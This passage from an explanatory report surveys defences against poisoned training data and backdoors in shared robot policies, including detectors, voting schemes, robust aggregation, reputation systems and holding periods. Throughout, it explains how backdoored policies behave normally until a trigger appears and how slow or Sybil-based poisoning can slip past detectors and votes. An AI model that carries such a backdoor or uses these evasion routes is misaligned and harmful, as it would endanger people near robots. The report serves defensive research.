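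The researchers tested this on four tasks with real robots. With OpenVLA, the attack's success rate fell from 90–97% to 3–7%, while success without a trigger fell by at most about three percentage points. With another VLA, the robot completed its original task in 74% of triggered runs on average, so stopping the harmful action did not always restore the intended behavior.

These main results come from policies trained with 30% poisoned data, compared with 0.9% in the smolVLA experiment. A policy trained on so many triggered examples may react more strongly to the trigger and give the detector a clearer signal. Li and colleagues report that recovery stayed above 80% when they varied the poisoning rate on one task, but this doesn't show how well the method would work against a handful of poisoned episodes.

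### What the monitors require

All these defences need benign runs or clean demonstrations from the robot's own setting. An owner who does not know the trigger cannot be certain that it was absent from these runs, though normal behaviour throughout is good evidence that it was. Collecting the runs also takes time, and a large change in the robot's surroundings may require new ones.

The monitors also need access to the policy's internal signals. Someone who runs a downloaded model such as SmolVLA or OpenVLA on their own computer can get this access. A customer who sends camera images to a company's server and receives only actions would have to rely on the company to run the monitor.

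Nearly all the evidence comes from attacks that the researchers reproduced themselves. The detectors can be used without knowing the trigger, but their designers chose signals that separate benign runs from particular kinds of triggered runs. TrustVLA and the image-cleaning methods cover visible triggers in a limited part of the image, so their results do not apply when the trigger is a word in the instruction or the arm's starting position. A low false-alarm rate on one backdoor is therefore weak evidence of protection against a different one.

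### Repairing the policy

Further training on clean demonstrations, the simplest repair, did not work in the industrial-arm study. After each of three different amounts of further training, the attack still succeeded in three or four of five triggered runs, and the robot never completed the sorting task.

The repair method in *TMT* instead trains the policy on scenes that contain the trigger. It uses two copies of the backdoored policy, a fixed teacher and a student that is trained. The teacher generates actions for a scene without the trigger, and the same actions then run in a matching scene with the trigger. This produces pairs of images that differ mainly in whether the trigger is present. The student learns to copy the teacher's normal actions for both images in each pair.

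In simulation, this raised the success rate with the trigger present from less than 1% to between 92% and 96% for all three backdoors, and changed the success rate without the trigger by at most 2.2 percentage points. The researchers could create the paired scenes because they already knew the trigger. An owner who has only received an alarm would first have to work out what caused the alarm, then recreate that cause in many matching scenes. A developer who still has the training data and has identified the poisoned episodes could delete them and train a new policy. The student-and-teacher method could help an owner who knows the trigger but has only the weights.

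## Limiting the influence of any one contributor

Filters and monitors protect a robot only if they detect the poisoned data. Developers can also plan for some of it to get through by limiting the harm it can do. The simplest way is to cap each contributor's share of the training data, but a cap still allows a lot of poison. In a pool the size of SmolVLA's, a 1% cap would allow one person to contribute 229 episodes, about as many as Bühler and Schutera projected an attack would need.

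### Separate policies that vote

In partition and vote, a stricter method, the developer splits the contributors into groups, trains one policy on each group's data, and has the policies vote on what the robot should do. A manipulator whose data is all in one group can corrupt only that group's policy. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proves how much poisoned data such a vote can withstand when the models classify images.

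The same count works for a robot that chooses from a fixed list of actions. Suppose 50 policies vote on what to do with a cup, and 32 vote to hold it, 10 to release it and 8 to move back. At worst, each corrupted group moves one vote from holding to releasing, which reduces the lead of 22 by two.

| Corrupted groups | Votes to hold | Votes to release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 10 |
| 10 | 22 | 20 |
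| 11 | 21 | 21 |
| 12 | 20 | 22 |

Eleven corrupted groups cannot change the result if ties go to holding, but the limit is ten if ties go to releasing. In general, when the leading action has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the most corrupted groups that cannot change the result is (n₁ − n₂) ÷ 2, rounded down, if ties go to the leading action. If ties go to the runner-up, the developer subtracts one from the lead before dividing.

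This guarantee doesn't depend on how the manipulator designed the poison. A developer who sees a vote of 32 to 10 can also conclude that clean data would have produced the same action, as long as no more than ten groups are corrupted. The action may still be wrong, because robots can learn mistakes from honest demonstrations too.

According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), voting also protects against backdoors, assuming the trigger has no effect on models trained without poisoned data. That may not hold for robots, since the trigger word in the Lego experiment apparently confused the unpoisoned model too. Such a trigger could split the votes of the unpoisoned policies and leave a smaller lead for the attacker to overcome. However, the robot can count the votes at every step, so it could stop and ask for help whenever the lead is small.

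### Keeping each contributor in one group

Levine and Feizi assigned each image to a group by its hash, so their guarantee counts poisoned images and not dishonest people. Doing the same with episodes would scatter one contributor's data. The datasets in SmolVLA's pool average about 48 episodes, and 48 episodes assigned at random to 50 groups would reach

50 × (1 − (49/50)⁴⁸) ≈ 31 groups

One ordinary dataset could then overturn a 32-to-10 vote. If the developer instead assigns all of a contributor's episodes to the same group, those 48 episodes reach only one group.

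A contributor's group assignment should depend only on who the contributor is. If the developer moved contributors between groups to keep the groups equal in size, one large upload could change the membership of many groups and alter many policies. The developer also needs to know who recorded each episode. When someone merges 400 datasets under one account name, a provenance record is the only reliable way to separate the contributors.

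### Continuous actions and the median

Most robot policies output numbers such as joint angles, and 50 policies would rarely output exactly the same number, so counting votes would be meaningless. Averaging the outputs would not solve this, because one corrupted policy can shift the average by any amount by outputting an extreme value.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, used the median, the middle value when the outputs are in order. Moving the median arbitrarily far requires control of about half the values. They showed that checking a median is equivalent to counting votes: each model in effect votes on whether the answer lies below a chosen limit. With an odd number of models T, of which L give a value at or below the limit, the median stays there after any

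L − (T + 1) ÷ 2

models change their output.

For example, five policies output positions for a cup of 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82 metres along a shelf, and the developer wants it no further than 0.815 metres. The median is within that limit if at least three of the outputs are. Four are, so the guarantee covers 4 − 3 = 1 corrupted policy. If the 0.80 output is changed to 100 metres, the median moves to 0.81 metres, while the average rises to more than 20 metres.

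In tests on ordinary prediction problems, Hammoudeh and Lowd could guarantee up to 50% of predictions when 1% of the training data was corrupt, and up to 30% when 4% was.

A robot arm's action may consist of seven numbers, and taking the median of each one separately can produce a combination that no policy proposed. If some policies reach around a bottle to the left and others to the right, the combined movement might knock it over. The gripper command is either open or close, so ordinary voting would suit it.

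Another way to use the median needs only one policy. *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) repeatedly split the training data into small random batches, ranked them by a measure of error, and trained on the middle one. Most batches must contain no corrupt data, so they have to be small. With 1% corruption, the limit is 33 recorded actions per batch, which leaves about 72% of batches clean. On a simulated one-legged hopping robot, performance barely changed with up to 20% corrupt data, whereas ordinary imitation learning failed badly. This corruption had no trigger, so the result is only weak evidence about backdoors.

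### What smaller training sets cost

Each policy in a vote learns from only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi's results for images show how much this can lower accuracy. The last column gives the number of training images that could be added or removed without changing the vote's result for at least half of the test images.

| Task | Groups | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Images withstood |
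|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| Everyday photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Everyday photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

Using more groups raises the maximum guarantee, which is half the number of groups. The extra groups helped with digits, an easy task. With traffic signs and photographs, the individual models became so poor that their votes were split, and both accuracy and protection fell.

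Robot datasets are small by comparison. A developer with 320 episodes can form six groups of about 50, roughly the number ACT needs for one task. Even a unanimous vote of six withstands only two corrupted groups if ties go to the rival. If all 320 episodes come from one contributor, grouping by contributor offers no protection.

In a large community pool, by contrast, many groups may have no recordings of the task the robot is performing. Hugging Face's first published community collection has 55 contributors, so splitting them into 50 groups would put about one person in each. Many of those people never recorded the task, so policies trained only on their data would be unreliable at it.

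Developers could reduce the loss by starting every policy from the same pretrained model, but a backdoor in that model could then influence all 50 votes, and the guarantee would cover only the data added afterwards. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) instead uses each training example in several models, in a fixed pattern that improves the guarantee. Better voting schemes may add little further protection. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, partition and vote comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided the models learn from as little data as possible.

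### Guarantees for offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from recordings that include a reward, a score for how well each step went. It can therefore learn to favor the recorded actions that led to higher rewards instead of copying all of them. Someone manipulating the data can falsify the rewards as well as the actions.

In *COPA*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) extended partition and vote to this setting. They divided the recordings by hash, trained a policy on each part, and calculated how many poisoned recordings each decision could withstand. They tested the method on two video games, Freeway and Breakout, and a driving simulator.

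| Environment | Reward with ordinary training | Reward with 50 policies voting | Average poisoning withstood per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.00 | 10.95 | 16.8 |
| Highway driving | 28.90 | 29.05 | 7.2 |
| Breakout | 97.60 | 60.25 | 2.1 |

Adding or removing a recording counts as one unit of poisoning, and replacing a recording counts as two. The Breakout rewards varied so widely between runs that the apparent loss is uncertain.

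The protection was strongest where decisions were easy. In Freeway, going forward is nearly always right, so the policies usually choose the same action. In Breakout, the critical decisions come when the ball approaches the paddle, and an attack on those few decisions can lose the game. A robot arm is probably more like Breakout, because the moment it opens its gripper matters more than most of the movement before it.

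Wu and colleagues also tried adding up votes from several recent steps. This improved the guarantees in Freeway, but in the driving simulator, counting the last four steps cut the reward from 29.05 to 13.43 because the car reacted too slowly. Running many policies also takes time. A Freeway run of up to 1,000 steps took 79 seconds instead of 2.5 with a version that adjusted how many recent steps it counted.

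COPA also guarantees a minimum total reward, which it finds by searching through every course of events that the poison could cause. The search requires a fixed list of actions and an environment without chance, and a real robot meets neither condition. The search also grows so quickly that Wu and colleagues limited it to 75 steps in Breakout.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the search by adding random noise during training. The method comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect a result. If J is the expected reward after training on clean data, and b is the highest possible reward, the expected reward after poisoning is at least

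e^(−ε) × (J − bδ)

Here ε and δ measure how much the poisoned recordings could change the outcome of training, and they grow with the number of such recordings. With ε = 0.5 and a negligible δ, the robot would keep at least 61% of its reward.

This works for continuous actions. On a simulated running robot, the noise reduced the average reward from 96.5 to between 83.4 and 90.5, depending on its strength. In Freeway, the method guaranteed at least half the reward with 7.17% of the recordings poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. These percentages exaggerate the difference because the datasets differ in size. In the newer dataset, 7.17% of 976 recordings is 70, while in COPA's original dataset, 0.008% of 121,892 is about 10.

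The guarantee covers average reward in an environment without triggers, so a robot that drops a knife whenever it sees a blue cube but otherwise works normally could easily satisfy it. Liu and colleagues also provide a guarantee for individual decisions, which is the relevant kind for a backdoor, but it applies only when the robot chooses its actions from a fixed list.

### Robots that share updates instead of recordings

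In federated learning, each robot keeps its recordings, trains a copy of the model on them, and sends only the resulting change to a server. The server combines the changes and returns the new model. This keeps household video private, but it also prevents anyone from inspecting the data for poison.

The usual way to combine the changes is to average them. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that one Byzantine participant, meaning one that sends false information, can set the average to any value. Suppose four honest robots propose changing a parameter by 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5. A fifth robot can make the average −1 by sending −9.4, because the honest changes add up to 4.4 and all five must add up to −5.

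*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed the trimmed mean, which discards equal numbers of the highest and lowest values before averaging the rest. In an example with five robots, four of them honest, removing one value from each end leaves 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1, which average 0.97. The four honest robots alone would have averaged 1.1.

Blanchard and colleagues proposed a different rule, Krum, which uses only one robot's change. For each change, the server adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest changes from other robots, where n is the number of robots and f is the maximum number that may be Byzantine. In this example, it counts the two nearest. The server then selects the change with the smallest total.

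| Robot | Proposed change | Krum total | Kept by the trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 | Yes |
| B | 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 | Yes |
| C | 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 | Yes |
| D | 1.5 | 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 | No |
| E (Byzantine) | −9.4 | 104.04 + 108.16 = 212.20 | No |

Krum selects robot B's change of 1.0. It measures the distance from each change only to its nearest neighbours, because two Byzantine robots could defeat a rule that measured the distance to all the others. One would send an extreme value to pull the average away from the honest robots' changes, and the other would send that average, which the rule would then select.

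Krum requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, so it tolerates one Byzantine robot among five and two among seven. A trimmed mean tolerates as many Byzantine robots as the number of values it removes from each end. Removing two values from each end of a group of five leaves only the median and tolerates two Byzantine robots. In a real model with millions of parameters, the trimmed mean treats each parameter separately, while Krum compares whole sets of changes.

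Robot D was honest, but neither rule used its change. The robot might work on thick carpet while the others work on tiles, and its experience may be what the shared model lacks. Krum's proof assumes that honest participants draw their data from the same source, which is rarely true of robots in different homes.

Disagreement among honest robots also gives a manipulator more room. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) shows that, for a slightly changed version of Krum, the squared error is at most

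6 × (1 + f ÷ (n − 2f))

times the average squared spread of the honest changes. For one Byzantine robot among five, the factor is 8. The honest changes in the example have an average squared spread of 0.065, so the result could be off by as much as √0.52, or 0.72. If the honest robots disagreed twice as much, the limit would double.

Adding more robots does not remove this influence. For a class of simpler learning problems, Yin and colleagues showed that no method can reduce the error below roughly

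(α + 1/√m) ÷ √n

where α is the Byzantine share, m is the number of robots and n is the number of examples each one has. With 100 robots and a Byzantine share of 10%, the two terms in the brackets are equal. Recruiting more robots shrinks only the term with m in it, while collecting more data on each robot shrinks the whole expression.

A careful manipulator would send changes that look ordinary. If robot E sent 0.9, both rules would treat it as an honest robot, and small pushes in the same direction could add up over hundreds of rounds. The rules prevent sudden sabotage more reliably than a backdoor built slowly.

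### Ratings from robots' own experience

Robots could rate the recipes they download, along the lines that RoboEarth's designers suggested. A robot could report whether a recipe succeeded, and the repository could rank recipes by their success rate.

The Google patent *Shared robot knowledge base for use with cloud computing system* (Hickman, Kuffner and colleagues, 2014) describes a more specific form of feedback. A robot downloads an object's properties, such as its weight, and compares them with its own measurements. The system then uses the difference to update the entry for the next robot. This would let one careful robot correct a false weight, but it would also let a dishonest robot replace a correct one unless the system considered who had sent the feedback.

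EigenTrust, a method from 2003 for file-sharing networks, weights each rating by the trust that others place in the rater. Each participant divides its trust among the others according to its experience with them. Trust then flows through the network until the scores settle. To keep groups of strangers from promoting one another, a fixed share a always returns to participants whom the operator already trusts:

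new score of j = (1 − a) × sum over all i of (score of i × share of i's trust given to j) + a × pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the operator's own starting trust in participant j.

In an invented example, the operator trusts only Ana, and a is 0.2. Ana gives 90% of her trust to Ben and 10% to a manipulator whose one good upload she liked. Ben gives all his trust to Ana. The manipulator has two accounts that rate only each other. The scores settle at 47% for Ana, 34% for Ben and 19% for the two fake accounts together. A hundred more fake accounts would share the same 19%. If Ana withdrew her rating of the manipulator, the scores of all the fake accounts would fall to zero.

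The manipulator therefore has to impress honest users, which a backdoor makes easy because the policy earns normal ratings until the trigger appears. Suppose a backdoored policy succeeds in 900 of its first 1,000 tasks. If the trigger then appears once and the robot drops a pan of hot water, the success rate falls only from 90% to 89.9%. By then the contributor has a good reputation, which makes their next upload look safer.

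A repository could investigate each report of serious harm, whatever the average rating, but it would still have to find the responsible data. A robot owner rates the finished policy, which may have been trained on episodes from hundreds of people, so a low rating doesn't identify who supplied the poisoned data. Ratings work better for maps, object models and recipes, where a false entry often fails the first time a robot uses it.

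### One manipulator with many accounts

Votes, trimmed means and ratings all lose their value in a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many contributors. In the vote of 32 to 10, a manipulator with 12 accounts, each in a different group, could overturn the result however ties were broken. If the developer assigned groups by a public hash of the account name, the manipulator could try names until each account landed in a different group. The developer could prevent this by hashing a secret value together with the name.

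A repository could make fake identities harder to create by requiring a separate physical robot for each one. Faking cars on Waze took a single server, whereas Simon Weckert spent over a year gathering the real phones he used to fake a traffic jam on Google Maps. Twelve arms at €225 each would cost €2,700, which might deter a prankster but not a company that wanted to sabotage a competitor. The repository would also need attestation to confirm that the robots existed, and the cheapest arms cannot provide it.

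Contributors could pay a deposit that they lose if someone proves that their data was poisoned. The deposit would have to stay locked for a long time, because a backdoor can remain hidden for months. Someone would also have to decide who was guilty, and detection tools raise too many false alarms to do this alone. Honest hobbyists might not upload at all if a faulty recording could cost them money.

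**Vouching.** An established contributor could introduce each newcomer and lose reputation if the newcomer cheated. The developer could also put everyone introduced by the same person into one voting group, so that a chain of fake accounts would control only one policy. Vouching would make it harder for newcomers without contacts to join, and a manipulator could still steal or buy an established account.

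Robots working near one another can use radio signals to detect one device posing as many. A signal bounces off walls and arrives from several directions at different strengths, in a pattern that depends on where the transmitter is. If ten supposed robots all produce nearly the same pattern, they are probably one device. Stephanie Gil and colleagues developed this approach for teams of robots. It doesn't require secret keys, but it works only within radio range, so it cannot identify fake accounts on a website.

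### Robot swarms that use tokens

Robots in a swarm can combine deposits and ratings without a central operator. Each robot keeps a copy of a blockchain, which is a hash-chained log, and all the robots follow the same rule for adding entries. A smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain, manages a limited supply of tokens that robots must spend to influence the group's decision.

For example, ten robots estimate how much of a floor is white, and each starts with 20 tokens. Submitting an estimate costs 5 tokens. The contract finds the median estimate, refunds every robot whose estimate is close to it, and divides the unrefunded tokens among them. Three Byzantine robots that always report a false value lose 5 tokens each per round and can no longer take part after four rounds. Creating new identities doesn't help them, because new identities receive no tokens.

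Volker Strobel, Alexandre Pacheco and Marco Dorigo tested a token economy with physical robots and in simulation, and reported in 2023 that it neutralised harmful Byzantine robots.

In the invented example, six Byzantine robots that agreed on a false value would control the median, and the honest robots would lose their tokens instead. An honest robot with a faulty sensor, or in an unusually dark corner, would also run out of tokens. Reaching agreement on each entry also takes time.

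A token system also needs something that several robots can measure independently, such as the layout of a corridor on a shared map or the weight of a common object. Recorded demonstrations can't be checked against each other this way, because two people may put a cup on a shelf in different but equally good ways, and a poisoned episode may closely match the legitimate ones except for a toy duck in the background.

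## Speed of sharing against time for checking

Every protection takes time, computing power or effort. If a repository spent a month checking each upload, robots would learn that a chair was in a corridor long after someone had moved it. The right amount of checking depends on how long the knowledge stays useful and how much harm a false entry could do.

### How fast different knowledge has to travel

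RoboEarth was fast enough for a robot to look up a task just before doing it. Tenorth and colleagues measured about 1.41 seconds to find the drink-serving recipe and match it to the PR2's capabilities, plus one to two seconds to download it. Information that changed faster stayed on the robot. Waibel and colleagues describe a local model of the robot's surroundings that typically updated tens of times a second, while the shared database model supplied updates at most once a second. The robot could therefore keep working safely when its network connection was poor.

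A robot's knowledge of where things are becomes less reliable over time. If something blocks its view of a bottle on a cupboard for two seconds, the bottle is probably still there. If the robot returns the next day, this is much less likely.

A report of a moved obstacle may be useful for only ten minutes, so it would be worthless after an hour-long check. A demonstration of putting a cup on a shelf may be useful for three years, and a week of checking would take up 0.6% of that time.

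### How long the checks take

Most automatic checks take seconds. The scanner in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), which looks for malicious code in software packages, takes 34 seconds per package on average. Agreement within a group can take longer. In *IPEK* (2026), a design in which vehicles rate one another's trustworthiness, a vehicle loses its credentials only after three low scores in a row. The scores come 50 seconds apart, so revoking them takes at least 100 seconds.

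| Check | Time | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying a hash-chained log of 500 entries | 0.14 seconds | Li |
| Attesting a small robot at start-up | 0.31 seconds | Gonzales and colleagues |
| Scanning a software package | 34 seconds | *Cutting the Gordian Knot* |
| Excluding a vehicle by repeated low scores | At least 100 seconds | *IPEK* |
| Watching 48 episodes of 15 seconds | 12 minutes | Calculation |
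| Running 120 physical trials of up to 30 seconds | Up to 1 hour, plus resetting | Calculation from the Lego experiment |
| Estimating the influence of 300 demonstrations | 36 hours | *CuraEval* |
| Retraining a language model with 1.61 billion parameters | 29.5 days on 48 GPUs | Donaghy and colleagues |

Replaying a 15-second episode in simulation takes about 15 seconds at normal speed, but building a model of the scene first could take a person hours.

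Some protections barely delay uploads but have other drawbacks. A vote among 50 policies adds no waiting time for contributors, but the developer has to train and run all 50. Attestation takes a fraction of a second, but requiring it would exclude the cheapest robot arms.

Extra work can also drive contributors away. An average SO-100 dataset has about 15 episodes, or just under four minutes of recording at 15 seconds each. If a repository asked for an hour of paperwork per dataset, the paperwork would take 16 times as long as the recording, and many hobbyists would probably stop uploading.

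Human review takes the most labour. Watching all 22,900 episodes in SmolVLA's pretraining data would take about 95 hours, so reviewers need a filter to choose what to watch. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested such a filter on 91,949 Python packages over 37 days. Each day, the filter flagged about 2.5 malicious packages and two harmless ones out of nearly 2,500. Robot repositories have no filter with comparable results against poisoned episodes.

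### Choosing a holding period

The holding period is the time an upload waits for checks before other robots may use it. A simple model shows what determines its best length. Each day of waiting costs v in lost usefulness. The upload is harmful with probability p, and releasing a harmful upload costs L. Checkers find harm at a rate r per day, so the chance that they have missed it after H days is e^(−rH). The expected total cost is

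vH + pL × e^(−rH)

Another day of waiting costs v and prevents about r × pL × e^(−rH) of expected harm. Waiting stops being worthwhile when these amounts are equal, which happens at

H = (1/r) × ln(rpL ÷ v)

All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose one upload in 1,000 is harmful and a harmful upload costs €100,000, so pL is €100. Waiting costs €5 a day, and r is 0.2. The best holding period is then 5 × ln(4), or about 6.9 days.

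| Holding period | Cost of waiting | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €100 | €100 |
| 3 days | €15 | €55 | €70 |
| 6.9 days | €35 | €25 | €60 |
| 14 days | €70 | €6 | €76 |
| 30 days | €150 | €0 | €150 |

The wait does not have to be exact, because any length between five and nine days costs within about €2 of the minimum. If rpL is no greater than v, the repository should publish at once. Here rpL is €20, so this applies to any upload that loses €20 or more of its value per day, which probably includes a report of a moved obstacle.

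The speed of checking matters more than the length of the wait.

| Rate of finding harm per day (r) | Best holding period | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | €100 |
| 0.05 | None | €100 |
| 0.2 | 6.9 days | €60 |
| 1 | 3.0 days | €20 |
| 5 | 0.9 days | €6 |

If nobody inspects uploads while they wait, r is zero, and holding them longer postpones the expected harm of €100 without reducing it. Waiting is also not worthwhile if checking is very slow, because each day of delay prevents less harm than it costs.

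Backdoors require a change to the model, since checkers may be unable to find some of them at all. If they can detect only a share d of harmful uploads, the best holding period becomes

H = (1/r) × ln(rdpL ÷ v)

With the original numbers, the wait falls to about 3.5 days if half of harmful uploads are detectable, and to zero if only a quarter are. A repository that cannot detect most backdoors would therefore gain more from better inspection than from a longer wait.

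### Waiting periods in software registries

Software registries have tried waiting periods on a large scale. Programmers upload packages of reusable code to registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript), and other people's software often downloads new versions automatically.

In March 2026, attackers used a stolen access token to upload altered versions of LiteLLM, a popular Python package. The altered versions stole passwords and other secrets from computers that installed them. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first report arrived after 1 hour 19 minutes, and PyPI blocked the versions 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload. By then they had been downloaded over 119,000 times. PyPI took 3 hours 42 minutes to block a similar attack on the telnyx package.

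A developer who waited three days before installing new versions would have avoided both attacks. PyPI recommends such a wait, and GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced a three-day default for Dependabot, a tool that proposes updates to a project's packages. Andrew Nesbitt's survey, *package managers need to cool down* (2026), lists waits in other tools ranging from two hours for VS Code editor extensions to 21 days for upgrades proposed by the security company Snyk.

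*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) looked at 1,462 popular projects before the three-day default. By the end of April 2026, 135 had chosen to set a wait, usually seven days, and none of them had abandoned it entirely. The feature was only ten months old, so this is limited evidence that developers tolerate the delay.

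The evidence that waiting prevents harm comes from past attacks. The programmer William Woodruff examined ten prominent attacks and estimated that a wait could cut exposure by 80–90%, as Brockmeier (2026) reports in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*. Eight of the ten had lasted less than a week. But such a review includes only attacks that somebody discovered. A seven-day wait would not have stopped a package mentioned in *CHASE* (2026), which stole login credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 until its discovery in November 2024, with 37,100 downloads.

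Poisoned robot data probably resembles that package more than LiteLLM. The LiteLLM malware ran as soon as someone installed it and sent data to an outside server, which users and security companies could notice. A poisoned episode does nothing until a developer trains on it and the trigger appears. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* acknowledges that waiting does little against dormant backdoors. Detection times of a few hours in software therefore do not justify a three-day wait for demonstrations.

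For one type of package, Dependabot counts the waiting period from the date a version was saved in Git instead of its release date. A version saved 100 days ago and released yesterday therefore passes a seven-day wait immediately. Robot datasets on the Hugging Face Hub also use Git, so a repository should count the wait from the time it received the files and restart it whenever they change.

### Who does the waiting

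Most of these tools make the user wait while the new version is public. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Cal Paterson objects that people who wait rely on others to install the package first and suffer any harm. He proposes an upload queue, in which the registry holds every new version while automatic scanners and volunteer testers examine it. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, already makes packages wait two to ten days before they enter its testing release.

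Woodruff replied that people who wait depend mainly on security companies, which have a financial incentive to find malware quickly. He agreed that upload queues would be better but thought it would be hard to take instant publication away from programmers who were used to it.

A queue suits a robot repository better, because the first robot to use a false recipe could injure someone. But a queue also removes ordinary users as a source of warnings. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from concerned users, who would have had no reason to look at the release if a queue had kept them from installing it. A queue therefore needs its own inspectors, or r may fall close to zero.

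Queues can also give the real contributor time to notice a theft. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes a process in which an automated system can submit a package, but a maintainer has to approve it before publication. GitHub's *npm adds preventive account protection for high-impact accounts* (2026) describes a 72-hour block on publishing from an account, meant to stop a thief who takes over the account, changes its email address and immediately uploads malicious versions.

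Urgent corrections are hard to handle in any review queue. If a shared recipe makes robots drop hot water, its replacement should not wait a week. But if contributors can skip the queue by calling an upload urgent, a manipulator can do the same. A repository could withdraw the old recipe immediately and still hold the new one for checks. Until the checks are finished, robots would have to manage without the recipe or return to an earlier approved version.

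### What open contribution adds

Strict entry requirements reduce the number of honest contributors as well as manipulators. Hobbyists record in kitchens, bedrooms and workshops whose lighting and clutter a laboratory might never reproduce. A policy trained without that variety may fail more often in ordinary homes, which is also a safety problem.

More contributors can also mean more inspectors. Suppose 20 people examine uploads independently, and each finds harm at a rate of 0.01 per day. Their combined rate is 0.2 per day, as in the earlier example. If stricter rules drive half of them away, the combined rate drops to 0.1. The best holding period happens to stay at 6.9 days, but the total cost rises from €60 to €85.

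But extra inspectors help only if they look at the data and can recognise the harm. Anyone can see that a robot in a video is moving the wrong object, but few people would notice that one number in a gripper command does not match the video. PyPI gives extra weight to reports from a group of trusted reporters, and their reports triggered the automatic quarantine of telnyx. A robot repository could stay open to everyone and still rely on a smaller group for quarantine decisions.

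### Vehicle certificates, where nobody can wait

Vehicle-to-vehicle communication shows what checking is possible when information is useful for only seconds. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes a US design in which each car broadcasts its position and speed up to ten times a second and signs every message. The receiving car verifies the signature before deciding whether to warn its driver.

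Nobody can review such a message before it is used, so the system checks senders beforehand and removes dishonest ones afterwards. Each car gets certificates that show it is an approved participant. If other cars detect implausible messages, they report them to a central authority, which can put the sender on a revocation list. Cars with the list ignore that sender.

To prevent tracking, a car changes certificates often, for example every five minutes, and the full system would issue each car about 1,000 certificates a year. Listing every certificate of a revoked car would make the revocation list far too long, so Brecht and colleagues include a value in each certificate that lets one entry identify all of that car's certificates.

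Distribution can still be too slow. Delivering a full revocation list can take longer than a car's trip, according to *Scalable & Resilient Vehicle-Centric Certificate Revocation List Distribution in Vehicular Communication Systems* (2020), which gives an average daily commuting time of 46 minutes. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) points out that a car can meet a compromised vehicle and drive out of its range before the revocation arrives.

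The European approach uses certificates that expire, which avoids sending cars lists of revoked certificates. Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials* that a vehicle caught sending false messages can continue until its last certificate runs out, and certificates may last for weeks. Shorter lifetimes would reduce this delay but increase network traffic.

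Scopelliti and colleagues propose that a protected component in each vehicle delete the vehicle's credentials when the authority orders it to. In earlier designs, the component also deleted them if it stopped receiving regular messages from the authority. An attacker could defeat this by blocking the deletion order and letting the regular messages through. Their design guarantees a maximum time for revocation even if an attacker delays or blocks orders, as long as the protected component remains secure.

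Robots could handle reports of moved obstacles in much the same way. They would immediately accept signed reports from approved robots, check them against their own sensor readings, and let them expire after a few minutes. Someone sending false reports could still cause a few unnecessary detours before losing access.

### Releasing to a few robots, or for a few actions

A repository can also release new knowledge to a small group before everyone else. Ten volunteers might try a new recipe with an empty plastic bottle and a person nearby. If each of them runs it 20 times and it fails dangerously in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

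1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87%

The same test would almost certainly miss a backdoor. If the trigger appears in one task out of 100,000, the chance of meeting it in 200 runs is 0.2%. A manipulator could also volunteer several robots and send in favorable reports, so the repository should choose the testers itself. Unlike the early installers in Paterson's objection, these testers would have agreed to take the risk.

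The repository could also restrict what robots may do with new knowledge. For the first week, a robot might use a new recipe only with light, unbreakable objects, at low speed and with nobody in reach. If this cut the cost of harm in the earlier example by nine-tenths, rpL would be €2 a day. This is below the €5 daily cost of waiting, so the repository could publish the upload at once for restricted use and hold it back only for other uses.

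The US vehicle system has a restriction of this kind. Its designers considered only warnings to drivers and excluded applications that steer or brake based on wireless messages alone. They therefore concluded that false messages would not directly make collisions more likely than without the system. They worried mainly that drivers would switch the system off after too many false warnings.

Restrictions are easier to apply to recipes than to trained policies. Software can read a recipe and reject a step that involves a knife, but a policy's weights contain no readable list of actions. A separate controller would have to limit the arm's speed, force and working area whatever the policy outputs, and these limits would not stop the robot from gently putting a knife in the wrong place.

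### Finding every policy that used a poisoned episode

If a repository publishes quickly and plans to recall harmful uploads later, it needs records that connect each upload to the robots it affects. In the earlier example, Ana's cup recordings passed through Ben's new labels and Clara's merged dataset. To trace a poisoned episode from Ana to a robot, investigators would need:

- the place of Ana's episode in Ben's and Clara's datasets, even if Clara renumbered it
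- the exact dataset version and selected episodes for every training run
- the starting weights of every policy that someone trained further
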